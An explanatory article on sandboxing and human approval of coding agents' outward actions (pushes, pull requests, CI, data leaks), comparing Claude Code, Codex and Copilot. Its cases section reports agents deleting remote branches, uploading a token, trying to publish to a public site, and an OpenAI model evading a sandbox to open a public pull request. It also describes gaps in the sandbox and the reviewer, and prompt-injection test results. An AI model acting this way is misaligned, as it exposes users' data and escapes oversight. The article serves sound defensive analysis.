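# Human confirmation for AI agent actions that leave the sandbox

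## What a sandbox contains and how an agent's work leaves it

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in steps by calling tools, such as a shell that runs commands or an editor that changes files. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Developers increasingly run these agents inside a sandbox, an enforced boundary that limits which files an agent's commands can change and which network addresses they can reach. If the agent makes a mistake inside the sandbox, the developer can usually restore the files and try again. But people mostly write software together, and the agent's work eventually has to go to a server, a colleague or a public page. An outward-facing action is one whose effects reach people or systems outside the sandbox.

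Human confirmation means holding such an action until a person agrees to it. Developers usually give it through an approval prompt, an on-screen request to allow or refuse one pending action. Prompts take time and attention, so vendors have looked for ways to show fewer of them, including sandboxes. How far a sandbox can replace human confirmation depends on what it encloses.

### Tool calls, commits and pull requests

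A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and gives its inputs, for instance the shell and the command `npm test`. A program around the model, called the harness, runs the tool and adds the output to the text the model continues from. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. The agent runs the test suite, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. Because the harness runs the tools, it can pause before running one and ask a person to confirm.

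Most projects keep their history with a program called git. A commit is a snapshot of the project's files that git records on the developer's own disk, along with a short message. A branch is a named line of commits. The remote repository is the copy of the code and its history on a shared server such as GitHub, and a push sends local commits there. A pull request is a proposal, visible to others, to merge a set of changes into the project. In continuous integration, or CI, a server automatically builds and tests the code when new code arrives or a pull request opens.

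### How the boundary works

According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code's sandbox limits shell commands' access to files and the network, and the operating system enforces both limits. The sandbox is off until the developer turns it on. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says that Codex's default permissions mode applies its sandbox automatically.

The sandbox restricts writing files more tightly than reading them. A sandboxed command can write to the project directory, a temporary directory and any directories the developer has added. It can read almost the whole disk, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless the developer lists those files as forbidden. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to protect. Even inside the project, a command cannot write to Claude Code's own settings, shell startup files or git's hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically.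 A command that could edit these files could loosen its own restrictions or plant code that later runs outside the sandbox.

The sandbox removes a command's direct connection to the network. On Linux, the command runs in a separate network space with no link to the outside. On macOS, the system by default blocks every connection except the one to a proxy, a relay program that runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the name of each requested host against a list of allowed destinations, which starts empty. The first time a command needs a new host, Claude Code asks the developer whether to allow it. In auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the developer's place, the agent names the hosts it needs and that model reviews them together with the command. Programs that ignore the proxy, as most database drivers do, fail to connect.

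Seatbelt, a framework built into macOS, and bubblewrap, an isolation tool for Linux, enforce the sandbox's limits. A permission rule evaluates the text of a command before it runs, and `npm test` looks harmless whatever the test script contains. The operating system restricts the running process and everything that process starts, so it blocks a forbidden write regardless of the model's goal, even if someone has tricked the model.

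Each kind of limit also protects the other. With open network access, a compromised agent could send the developer's SSH keys (the files that prove her identity to servers) to a stranger. With open file access, it could alter system files to gain network access.

### What runs outside it

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only part of the agent. The tools that read, edit and write files, and those that search and fetch from the web, run outside it and follow permission rules instead. The Read tool can still open a file that the developer has blocked for sandboxed commands, unless a separate rule blocks it, and the sandbox's list of allowed hosts does not restrict the tool that fetches web pages. The University of Vermont also notes in its guidance on Claude Code that a control on one path to a file does not automatically cover the other.

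Local MCP servers also run outside the sandbox, with the developer's full access. These helper programs connect an agent to other services, such as an issue tracker or a chat system. When an agent posts a comment through one, the request bypasses the proxy. This is a large gap for outward-facing actions, because posting to other services is a major reason people install these servers.

Shell commands can also run outside the sandbox. A developer can list commands that always run unsandboxed, which Anthropic recommends only for trusted tools that cannot work inside it. When a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent may retry it unsandboxed. In Manual mode, where Claude Code asks before most actions, the retry brings up a prompt, but an existing rule that allows the command also approves the retry without one. If the sandbox cannot start, for example because a required package is missing,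 Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Administrators can change the settings to prevent both unsandboxed retries and running commands when the sandbox cannot start.

A developer can widen the boundary by putting the entire Claude Code process, including its file tools and MCP servers, inside a container or virtual machine, or by using a cloud session on a machine that Anthropic runs. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends one of these wider boundaries for unattended work because the shell sandbox alone is not sufficient.

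### One bug fix, action by action

Suppose a web shop shows customers the wrong delivery date. A developer asks Claude Code to fix the bug and propose the fix to her team. She works on a Mac in Manual mode, with sandboxed commands set to run without prompts. The project's remote repository is on GitHub.

| Step | Typical action | Where the effect lands | Whose credentials |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Read the code | The Read tool opens source files | Her laptop; the text also goes to the model's provider | Her account with the provider |
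| Edit | The Edit tool changes the date function | Her laptop | None |
| Run the tests | `npm test` | Inside the sandbox | None needed |
| Install a package | `npm install` | Crosses the boundary: a request goes out and code comes in | None for a public package; her registry token for a private one |
| Commit | `git commit` | Inside the sandbox | None |
| Push | `git push` | Crosses the boundary: the remote repository | Her GitHub token |
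| Open a pull request | `gh pr create` | Crosses the boundary: GitHub and her colleagues | The GitHub token that the `gh` program has stored |

She can undo everything the first three steps change. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so she can rewind to an earlier state. In Manual mode, the Edit tool requires her approval before it changes a file, but a sandboxed shell command can change the same file without it. Even with a sandbox, her prompts and the files the agent reads go to Anthropic or whichever provider runs the model.

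Installing a package is the first action that crosses the sandbox boundary, and most of the data comes in. The agent needs to reach the package registry's host, so Claude Code prompts the user about it once. Packages contain other people's code and can include scripts that run on installation. These scripts run inside the sandbox, where they can read most of the disk and contact any host that the user has already allowed. They can also use secrets in environment variables, the named values that a program receives when it starts. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, sandboxed commands inherit these variables by default, including credentials.

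A commit stays on the laptop, even though it feels like a step towards publication. Git writes it to a folder inside the project, where the sandbox permits writing, and she can remove it before anyone else has a copy.

The agent's work leaves the sandbox when the agent pushes it to GitHub. Git over HTTPS goes through the proxy once the developer has allowed github.com. (On a Mac, git over SSH fails inside the sandbox even when the host is allowed, so she uses an HTTPS address and a token.) Her approval covers the host for the rest of the session, and fetches and pushes go to the same host. If she allowed github.com an hour ago so the agent could fetch a colleague's changes, the agent can now push without another prompt, unless she has written a rule that tells Claude Code to ask before every `git push`. Such a rule applies even to sandboxed commands.

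Opening the pull request requires `gh`, GitHub's command-line program. On macOS, `gh` may fail inside the sandbox because it cannot verify the server's security certificate. Anthropic suggests listing it among the commands that run outside the sandbox, so Mac users may well end up exempting it. It then runs with the user's full access and stored credentials. In Manual mode, the exemption restores the ordinary prompt unless an existing rule allows the command.

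Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code has started interactive terminal sessions in auto mode instead of manual mode on every plan, unless a setting changes this. In auto mode, a push to the project's own repository runs without a prompt, and so does a pull request that matches what the developer asked for. The reviewing model still blocks some actions by default, such as a push that contains secrets or a pull request to someone else's repository that the developer did not name.

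In the example, every action that leaves the sandbox and needs a credential uses the developer's own. GitHub receives the push from her account, with her permissions, and has no separate identity for the agent. The sandbox can hide a credential from the commands that use it by giving them a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real token in requests to hosts she has approved. This makes the token hard to steal, but the agent can still use it to make authenticated requests to those hosts.

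Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes cloud sessions in which the GitHub token never enters the sandbox. Git inside the sandbox holds only a limited credential, and a proxy checks each request before attaching the real token, for example to make sure that a push goes only to the configured branch. This limits where the agent can push, but the agent still decides what the commits contain.

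### Fewer prompts, and what still gets through

In the same October 2025 post, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use.

The baseline explains a good part of the 84% reduction in prompts. At the time, Claude Code asked before changing any file or running any command except a few harmless ones such as `echo`. An agent fixing a bug spends much of its effort on searches, builds and test runs, and almost all of those can run inside a sandbox, so a large reduction is to be expected. It is hard to guess how large the reduction would be for another team, because Anthropic didn't give the number of users, sessions or commands, or break down the remaining prompts by type. Anthropic also sells the product, and nobody outside the company has checked the figure. Auto mode is now the usual starting point, so many users no longer see the prompts that the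 84% was measured against.

More importantly, the figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevents, only how many prompts it avoids. Anthropic wrote that sandboxing "safely" reduces prompts, but it published no count of incidents with and without the sandbox. A sandbox could prevent more harm than the drop in prompts suggests, or less. It stops a hidden write to a system file that a tired developer would have approved. But it also lets a command delete a morning's uncommitted work in the project directory, where a prompt might have given her the chance to refuse. Fewer prompts may well leave people more attentive to the ones that remain, but the figure doesn't show whether that happens.

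Anthropic now claims less for the sandbox than it did in the 2025 post, where it wrote that sandboxing leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated". (A prompt injection is text planted in something the agent reads to make it follow an attacker's instructions.) In its current documentation, Anthropic calls the sandbox "not a complete isolation boundary" and warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can open a path for stolen data. Anthropic also states that any setup that permits outgoing traffic can leak whatever the agent can read.

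The newer wording is correct, as the bug fix shows. The proxy decides by host name. By default it does not decrypt traffic, so it cannot inspect the contents, and it may not detect when a program names an allowed host and then uses the encrypted connection to reach a different one. Anthropic offers an experimental setting that decrypts traffic, but it does so to insert masked credentials and does not filter content. OpenAI's controls for its own staff also work by destination. *Running Codex safely* describes a policy that allows expected hosts, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

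GitHub is an expected host for almost any team, because the fix has to go there to reach anyone. A commit that corrects the delivery date and one that also happens to include a file of customers' addresses therefore go over the same connection, with the same token. The sandbox protects the laptop equally in both cases, but it does not tell the two commits apart, so a person or another check has to do that before the push.

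## What a push or a pull request sets off

Suppose the agent pushes its fix for the delivery-date bug, and an hour later the developer sees that the commit also contains the file of customers' addresses. She can delete the branch in seconds, but a colleague may already have downloaded it, and a server may already have run the code. GitHub may also keep the commit after she deletes the branch.

Anyone with read access to the repository can fetch a pushed commit, and their clone (a downloaded copy of the repository) keeps it whatever happens to the original. A push to a branch otherwise attracts little attention. A pull request attracts more, because GitHub notifies the people who watch the repository and any requested reviewers, often by email, which can't be recalled. Some project maintainers already have a backlog of notifications, and in April GitHub (2026) added a way to sort them by date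 to help. If the repository is public, GitHub also adds the event to a public activity feed, which outsiders can copy and keep.

### The code runs again, with more credentials

Many teams run continuous integration (CI) on every push. On GitHub, a workflow file in the repository lists the commands to run and the events that start them. By default, anyone with write access to a repository can trigger its workflows, as GitHub (2026) noted in June when it introduced rules to restrict this. The agent has that access through the developer's account.

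On her laptop, `npm test` ran inside the sandbox and needed no credentials, but in CI it runs on a server outside her sandbox. A workflow that starts on a push gets an access token for the repository and can use its secrets, GitHub's term for stored passwords and keys. Suppose the agent wrote a test that starts by emptying whatever database the settings point to. That database is a scratch copy on the laptop, but in CI it could be the shop's real one if the workflow gives the test the real password. In its March security roadmap, GitHub (2026) acknowledged that secrets are hard to use safely because they apply to a whole repository or organization.

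GitHub treats code from strangers more carefully. Someone without write access to a project usually pushes to a fork, which is a separate repository that starts as a copy of the original, and opens a pull request from there. According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, the ordinary `pull_request` event then runs the stranger's version of the code and workflow file, but with a read-only token and no other secrets. The run may also have to wait for a maintainer's approval. GitHub (2021) introduced this requirement for first-time contributors, and projects can now configure who needs approval. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* advises maintainers to inspect the changes before approving, especially any to workflow files. An unsolicited pull request may therefore create work for a maintainer before any of its code runs.

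A similar event, `pull_request_target`, has caused much more trouble. It runs the project's own workflow, with the project's secrets, whenever a pull request arrives. This is safe if the workflow only does something like adding a label. But some maintainers have the workflow download and run the pull request's code so they can test outside contributions with secrets available. Anyone who can open a pull request can then run commands with the project's credentials by putting them in a build script. GitHub says that this pattern, known as a "pwn request", was the root cause of several supply-chain compromises, which are attacks that reach a program's users through the code it depends on.

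In June, GitHub (2026) changed the standard tool for downloading code in a workflow so that it blocks the common forms of this mistake by default. GitHub also plans to block the event by default in public but not private repositories from December 2, 2026, unless a project has its own policy. An agent can do damage without being hostile, for example if a badly written clean-up script runs with a stranger's credentials.

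Comments can start workflows too. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* lists an event for creating, editing or deleting a comment on an issue or pull request. If a project has set up a workflow for that event, an agent that posts a harmless-looking comment may start a job on someone's server.

### What remains after a deletion

The developer will probably first think of removing the commit that contains the address file and force-pushing, which replaces the branch's history on the server with her own version. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that the removed commit may survive in other people's clones and forks, in pull requests that refer to it, and in cached pages on GitHub itself. Those pages can be opened with the commit's hash, the long identifier that git computes from the commit's contents. The hash is not always hard to find, because a pull request still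 mentions the old commits after a force-push, according to GitGuardian's *Demystifying GitHub Cached Views*.

Forks make pushed data harder to retract. A repository and its forks form a network that shares git data, as GitHub's *Forks* explains. Someone who knows where to look can sometimes reach a commit in a public fork through the original repository, even after the fork's owner deletes the fork. If the owner of a public repository makes it private, its public forks stay public in a separate network. If the owner deletes the public repository, an active fork takes its place at the head of the network.

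Truffle Security objected that the average user sees the separation between private and public repositories as a security boundary, but that this boundary does not always hold. The company sells tools for finding leaked credentials, so it has an interest in alarming people about leaks. But GitHub told the company that the design was intentional, and GitHub's documentation describes much the same behaviour, so the disagreement is about whether users understand the design.

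How much of this the developer has to deal with depends on what leaked. If it was a password, GitHub advises her to revoke or replace it first. That may be enough, because the old password no longer works and can stay in the history. She can't replace her customers' addresses, so if those leaked, she has to remove the file.

To do that, she rebuilds the history on her laptop without the file, using a tool such as git-filter-repo, and force-pushes the result. GitHub won't let her overwrite the internal references that pull requests rely on, so she has to ask GitHub Support for help and say how many pull requests the change affects. Support then detaches or deletes those pull requests, clears the cached pages and purges the data from storage, if she has cleaned up everything else and no fork still refers to the data. GitHub does this only for sensitive data, and only when replacing a credential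 would not solve the problem. If a stranger's fork contains the file, she has to find the owner and persuade them to remove it herself, because GitHub does not give out contact details.

A single push that took the agent about a second can force her colleagues to discard their clones or clean them step by step. If one of them pulls and pushes from an old clone in the usual way, the file comes back. Anyone with an old clone can also compare it with the new history to find exactly what she removed.

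### Four outward actions compared

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the same git push command can be routine or a leak, depending on where it sends the code. The table compares four actions an agent might take with the same fix.

| Action | Who can see it | What it sets off | What undoing it takes |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Push to the agent's own branch in a private repository | Everyone with read access | CI, possibly with the project's secrets | Delete the branch; if it held a password or key, replace that too |
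| Force-push over shared history | The same people, whose clones no longer match the server | CI, and confusion in open pull requests | Find the old commits, push them back and help colleagues repair their branches |
| Pull request to a stranger's public project | Anyone | Notifications, and CI with limited credentials, sometimes after a maintainer approves it | Close it; only the project's administrators can hide it |
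| File on a public code-sharing site | Anyone who finds it or has the link | Usually no CI and no review | Delete the file; other people's copies remain |

A push to the agent's own branch is the mildest of the four because nobody else is building on that branch. If the contents are fit for colleagues to see, deleting the branch is a complete remedy. The developer can also restore the branch of a closed pull request with a button, according to GitHub's *Deleting and restoring branches in a pull request*. The forum thread *Is there an expiry time on restoring a deleted branch in a merged pull request* quotes a 2013 GitHub helpdesk reply saying there is no deadline for this, but that evidence is old and second-hand.

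A force-push over shared history does damage even if every file in it is harmless. It can drop commits that colleagues have added since the agent last fetched. The rewritten commits get new hashes, which breaks any automation that relied on the old ones, and review comments on open pull requests may disappear. Git's copies help the developer here, because the old commits usually survive in someone's clone and that person can push them back. This is easy in the first ten minutes and gets harder once people have built on both versions.

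Deleting a branch that someone still needs is a similar accident. Trinder (2020), a developer advocate, deleted one by hand from both GitHub and the local machine while tidying up, and GitHub immediately closed the open pull request that depended on it. Trinder found the repair fairly simple because git had recorded each commit under its own hash.

A developer whose agent opens a pull request on a stranger's project can close it, but the page stays up and she depends on other people to remove it. In *Delete an unmerged pull request*, kazitek asked on GitHub's forum how to delete one opened by accident from the wrong account. The answer was to close it and leave a comment explaining why, since support deleted pull requests only when they contained something like a password. In July 2026, GitHub began letting repository administrators archive a pull request, which hides it from everyone else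 (*Repository admins can archive pull requests*, 2026). This helps maintainers clear away spam, but the developer still has to ask an administrator to archive her request.

The owner can delete a file from a public code-sharing site, such as GitHub's Gist service for single files and snippets, without anyone's help, but she has to know that it is there. A maintainer who receives a pull request may well complain about it, whereas a stray file may go unread until the wrong person finds it. Of the four, I think this is the one where a serious mistake could go unnoticed the longest.

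### Cases in which agents acted unasked

Agents have taken several of these actions when nobody wanted them to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases from an internal log of agents' misbehaviour. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the remote repository's branches, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local branches. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal compute cluster. The token stayed within the company, but until it was revoked, anyone who could read it there could have used the engineer's access to GitHub. Anthropic does not report whether anyone recovered the branches or misused the token.

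Anthropic also described an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the leak and asked the user what to do next. In a similar case from the log, an agent tried to share a debugging script through a Gist.

The case in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is the best documented because the action succeeded and other people responded to it. It involved an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. During an evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the contest's instructions tell participants to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. The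 model followed the contest's instructions, got past a sandbox that should have stopped it, and opened pull request 287 on the public repository.

OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but several participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. Six later record submissions cite it. One of the six came from another AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. Opus read the pull request, built on its findings and credited it. Even if the contest's administrators had been able to archive the pull request and had done so at once, people who had already read it would still have known the idea.

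After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. Before restoring limited access, it trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. The pull request doesn't seem to have harmed anyone outside OpenAI, and it helped the other contestants. But the model published it against OpenAI's instructions, and the next pull request might contain something more sensitive than a training trick.

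### Why it happens, and how often

Anthropic distinguishes four causes of dangerous actions. An overeager agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would approve. An agent can make an honest mistake about scope, such as assuming a shared branch is its own. A prompt injection can redirect an agent. A misaligned model would pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic says it does not currently see this in practice.

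Real cases don't always fit one category. Anthropic attributes the deleted branches to overeagerness, but also to a misinterpreted instruction, which sounds more like a mistake about scope. The agent was mistaken if it thought the user meant the remote branches, and overeager if it had no clear idea and deleted them anyway, but the command log would look the same in both cases. The fallback to a public site is easier to classify. The agent had a report to deliver, and when the approved route failed, it took the next one that worked, regardless of who could read the result.

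In OpenAI's case, the contest's organizers wrote their instructions in good faith for anyone who wanted to enter, so this was not a prompt injection. But the model put instructions it had read ahead of an explicit order from the people it was working for, and an attacker who plants instructions relies on exactly that. I expect a model that makes this mistake with friendly text to be at some risk from hostile text too.

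None of the outward actions described here came from a real attack, so the evidence that planted instructions can cause them comes from tests. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to run 72 scenarios ten times each, with hidden instructions aimed at outcomes such as data leaks and financial fraud. Without a reviewing model, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an average of 0.09% against Anthropic's latest models. Anthropic paid for the comparison and its models did better, which is a reason for caution about the gap between the companies. The smaller claim, that planted text can make a capable agent act against its user, doesn't depend on that gap. The percentages are success rates for attacks designed to work, and don't measure how often a developer's agent will encounter one.

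The case reports also don't show how often agents take actions outside the sandbox without being asked. Anthropic tested its reviewing model on 52 real overeager actions, which it picked from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. These examples are useful, but without a denominator they don't give a rate. They also leave out actions nobody noticed, and some accidents are easier to notice than others. A team will soon notice that a branch has been deleted, but it may never notice and log a file posted to a public site.

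Among sessions in which a person approved the actions, Anthropic reports that 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, against 2.4% in auto mode. These are not rates for all sessions, because Anthropic drew the sample from sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, in May and June 2026, and only from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm. The percentages also cover every kind of serious harm, including deleted database rows, so they are weak evidence about pushes and pull requests in particular.

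Counting blocked actions doesn't solve the problem, because a refusal may stop a harmless command as well as a dangerous one. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, has had at least one refusal in about 10% of its sessions since mid-May, but that figure doesn't separate the two. To get a real rate, someone would have to count all the pushes, pull requests and posts that agents made over some period and check a random sample with the users. Neither Anthropic's posts nor OpenAI's include such a count.

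## Which outward-facing actions should wait for a person

A team has to decide which actions to hold for confirmation without knowing how often its agents go wrong, but it can judge each action by the consequences of a mistake and by whether anyone asked for it. Six questions cover most cases: whether the developer can undo the action, who will see the result, what data the action carries, who else it affects, what it starts automatically, and whether the developer asked for this specific action.

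### Six tests for an action

An action counts as reversible if the developer can easily restore the earlier state herself before anyone relies on the new one. Deleting a branch that the agent pushed a minute ago usually qualifies, but sending a notification email doesn't. Some actions that never leave the laptop also fail this test. For example, `git reset --hard` discards her uncommitted edits, and no colleague has a copy. Since June 19, 2026, according to Anthropic's changelog, Claude Code's auto mode has blocked that command and several like it when the user didn't ask to discard her work.

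The people who can see an action are easy to confuse with the people it affects, but an action can pass either of these tests and fail the other. Thousands of strangers may be able to see a public pull request that disturbs only one maintainer. Hardly anyone sees the agent delete a colleague's branch, but the colleague loses a morning.

A project's settings determine what an action triggers automatically, so reading the command isn't enough to predict it. For example, most comments only inform people, but some projects run a bot that deploys the site when someone posts `/deploy`. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists comments that act as commands to automation among the actions auto mode blocks by default, but not ordinary comments.

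The developer's request can authorize some of these actions but not all. If she tells the agent to force-push her own branch, she has accepted the loss of the old commits, which were hers. But she can't agree on her customers' behalf to publishing their addresses. The agent therefore has to be able to proceed, ask first, or refuse and leave her to take the action herself if she insists.

Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes a similar distinction in Claude Code's settings between "soft" blocks, which a specific request from the user can lift, and "hard" blocks, which no request can. Force-pushes and production deployments (releases to the live service) are soft blocks. The only built-in hard block covers data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets outside the user's trusted systems. To send them anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

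### The same push, routine or a leak

The rule "ask before every push" treats very different actions alike, though it would be easy to write. Suppose the agent runs `git push origin delivery-date`, where `origin` is a nickname for a server address and `delivery-date` is the branch. The push is routine if the address belongs to the web shop's private repository and the commit corrects one function, but the same command leaks the shop's pricing code if the repository is public and the commit includes that code.

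`git remote set-url` can also change the address behind the nickname `origin` during a session without altering the push command. The automated reviewer in auto mode therefore trusts only the addresses the repository had when the session started. It blocks a change of address unless the user named the new one.

Whether a push should wait for a person also depends on the branch. By default, auto mode lets the agent push to the branches of its own repository, but it treats branches with names such as `production`, `release` and `gh-pages` separately. A push to one of these branches may release the code to customers within minutes.

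Anthropic's rules also depend on what is being committed. A project's own code may go to the project's own repository, public or private. Confidential material from elsewhere may go to a private repository but not a public one. A private repository isn't enough protection for passwords and personal data. The agent may commit something from a sensitive file, such as an export of user data, only if the user has named both the file and the destination. This is sensible because a private repository may be open to hundreds of people who don't need that data.

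The text accompanying a code change can also expose private data, even when the code doesn't. An agent investigating the delivery-date bug might query the shop's live system and paste the response, including a customer's email address, into the pull request description as evidence. Since version 2.1.203, auto mode has blocked this unless the user named both the details to be shared and the recipient, which here means anyone who can see the repository.

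A commit that contains no secret can still cause one to leak later. If the agent edits a CI workflow to pass the database password to a new outside service, the password leaks when the workflow runs. Auto mode blocks that push on any branch. To clear the block, the user has to say that she wants the password sent to that service, because telling the agent to push isn't enough.

All this depends on knowing who can read the destination, and the automated reviewer can get that wrong. Anthropic's August announcement says that the reviewer checks whether a push or pull request is going somewhere public, private or trusted. According to the configuration documentation, it assumes that a repository is private unless the server and name suggest otherwise or the conversation shows that it is public. Anthropic notes that in the checks Claude Code itself requests, the reviewer reads the user's messages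 and the agent's commands, but not the output of those commands. So if the agent asks GitHub whether a repository is public, the reviewer won't see the answer. A public repository with an ordinary name could therefore pass as private, so a team that has one should specify in its settings that it is public.

### What counts as asking

In the strictest part of auto mode, Anthropic tells the automated reviewer to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. An action isn't authorised just because it serves the user's goal. If the user asks "can we fix this?", that counts as a question, not an instruction.

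An agent asked to "clean up old branches" deleted remote branches, though the request could have meant only local ones. When a request is this vague, the agent can reasonably act on the reading that is easy to undo and ask about the other. Here, it could have listed the remote branches and asked whether to delete them from the server, and the user could have answered in a few seconds.

In another of Anthropic's cases, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked through the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A request has to cover both the action and its target, and the user had asked for a cancellation without identifying that job, which might have belonged to a colleague.

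"Fix this and open a pull request" authorises a pull request and the push it requires, but not a pull request to another project. Suppose the agent finds that the wrong delivery date comes from an open-source date library the shop uses. Sending a fix to the library's maintainers, as a helpful engineer naturally would, would show strangers the developer's name, and possibly details of her employer's code, and give them a change to review. Since version 2.1.200, released on July 3, 2026, auto mode has blocked pull requests to a different repository or organization unless the user named it.

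Under these rules, the more damage an action could do, the more specific the request generally has to be. An ordinary pull request only has to match the task. A force-push needs an explicit request such as "force-push this branch", so "clean up the repo" isn't enough. To include personal data in a pull request, the agent needs a request that names the item and the recipient.

This rule is easier to write than to apply. Anthropic examined cases in which its reviewer let a dangerous action through. In most of them, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It treated "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, or an earlier approval as permission for a similar action later. People often interpret each other's instructions this generously, which is probably why the error is hard to remove.

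Ignoring the user's requests also works badly. Anthropic tried a version of the reviewer that saw only the agent's actions and none of the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version tried, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A team that judged actions only by their consequences would also make users confirm instructions they had just typed.

Authorisation also has to come from the right person. An agent can launch other agents for parts of its work, and in Claude Code their messages to each other can assign tasks but never count as the user's approval. In July 2026, Anthropic also added an explicit statement to the notices about background tasks that no human had said anything, to keep agents from acting on approvals that existed only in the transcript. The contest instructions that led OpenAI's model to open its pull request weren't valid authorisation,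 because the organisers' authority to invite entries didn't extend to releasing OpenAI's results.

A user can withdraw permission as well as give it. If she writes "don't push until I review", auto mode blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow. The block stays until she says she has done the review, and the agent can't lift it by deciding for itself that the review has happened.

It is less settled whether a plain coding task implies permission to push code or open a pull request. On July 1, Anthropic changed some of Claude Code's background agents to commit, push and open a draft pull request when they finished, instead of stopping to ask. In early August it changed this again, so that background sessions still commit and push when they finish but open a draft pull request only when the task calls for one (Anthropic, 2026). The second version fits the tests better. A pushed branch mostly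 sits until someone looks at it, whereas opening a pull request means asking colleagues for their time, which a developer who only wanted a fix to try out hasn't told the agent to do.

### The defaults in three products

Claude Code loosened auto mode's limits on direct pushes in July 2026. Before version 2.1.203, auto mode blocked every direct push to the default branch, usually called `main`, from which most teams build their product. Version 2.1.203, released on July 7 (Tech Dev Notes, *Claude Code 2.1.203*, 2026), allowed routine pushes to `main`. Version 2.1.211, released on July 15 (Tech Dev Notes, *Claude Code 2.1.211*, 2026), allowed pushes to any branch of the repository except those whose names mark them as deployment targets. Force-pushes stay blocked unless the user asks for one.

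Branch protection, a server-side setting, can still block a push to `main`, for example by requiring an approved pull request first. Large teams generally have it. A small team that had relied on auto mode to keep its agents from pushing to `main` lost that safeguard in July and may not have noticed.

OpenAI's Codex uses the sandbox boundary, rather than a list of actions, as the starting point for deciding when to ask. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says the agent runs with network access off by default, and a separate approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. Under the `on-request` policy, Codex works inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it. Under the stricter `untrusted` policy, it asks before running any command outside a trusted set, and under `never` it doesn't ask at all. A push needs the network, so under `on-request` Codex should ask first, whether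 the push contains a one-line fix or the customer database.

By default, the user answers these prompts, but she can hand eligible ones to a second agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes who reviews a request but not the sandbox's limits. The feature was already in Codex 0.144.5, the latest public version on July 17, 2026.

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent runs on a server rather than the developer's laptop, so GitHub can restrict what it can do. GitHub's current documentation says the agent can push to only one branch, either a new one whose name begins with `copilot/` or the branch of an existing pull request in which someone mentioned it. It has no general access to git commands. It can't mark its own pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it. The person who requested the work can't approve the pull request either, so if a team requires an approval, it has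 to come from someone else.

Copilot also holds CI workflows on the agent's code until someone with write access looks at the code and clicks a button. GitHub says this is because workflows can have access to secrets. Administrators can turn this requirement off.

| Action | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with `on-request` | Copilot cloud agent |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Push to the working branch | Proceeds after a check of the content | Asks, because it needs the network | Proceeds |
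| Push to `main` | Proceeds since July 2026 | Asks | Can't |
| Force-push | Blocked unless the user asks for it specifically | Asks | Can't; simple pushes only |
| Pull request in the same project | Proceeds if it matches the request | Asks | Draft only |
| Pull request to another project | Blocked unless the user named the project | Asks | Can't; no access to other repositories |
| CI on the new code | Follows the project's settings | Follows the project's settings | Waits for a person |
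| Merge | Blocked if no human has approved the pull request | Asks | Can't |

Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* describes an even stricter limit, under which Copilot prepares changes and a person decides whether to create a pull request. According to GitHub's own page, the agent creates draft pull requests. The difference may depend on how someone starts the task, but in both cases a person merges the changes.

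Most of Copilot's limits don't depend on anyone's judgement. For example, the agent has no means of pushing to `main`. Claude Code on a laptop usually holds the developer's own credentials, so a model has to judge which uses of them she would want. This protection is weaker, but it also covers whether the content belongs in the repository, which Copilot's branch limit doesn't. (GitHub runs a separate scan for secrets in the code Copilot writes.) Codex's boundary is simple and leaves little room for argument, but its prompts don't separate serious cases from trivial ones, so the person answering them has to.

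### Every crossing, or only the exceptions

The products differ because their makers, and security people generally, disagree about what a confirmation prompt is for. Some think a person should confirm every action that leaves the sandbox, while others think she should confirm only actions she can't undo or didn't ask for.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* makes the best case for confirming every action that leaves the sandbox. It comes from the company's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them and worries mainly about instructions planted in a repository, a pull request or a tool's response. An agent that has read such instructions may behave normally until it has permission to reach the network, then use that permission for something else. NVIDIA therefore recommends approval for every instance of an action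 that breaks the isolation, and says that allowing it once and letting it run many times "is not an adequate control".

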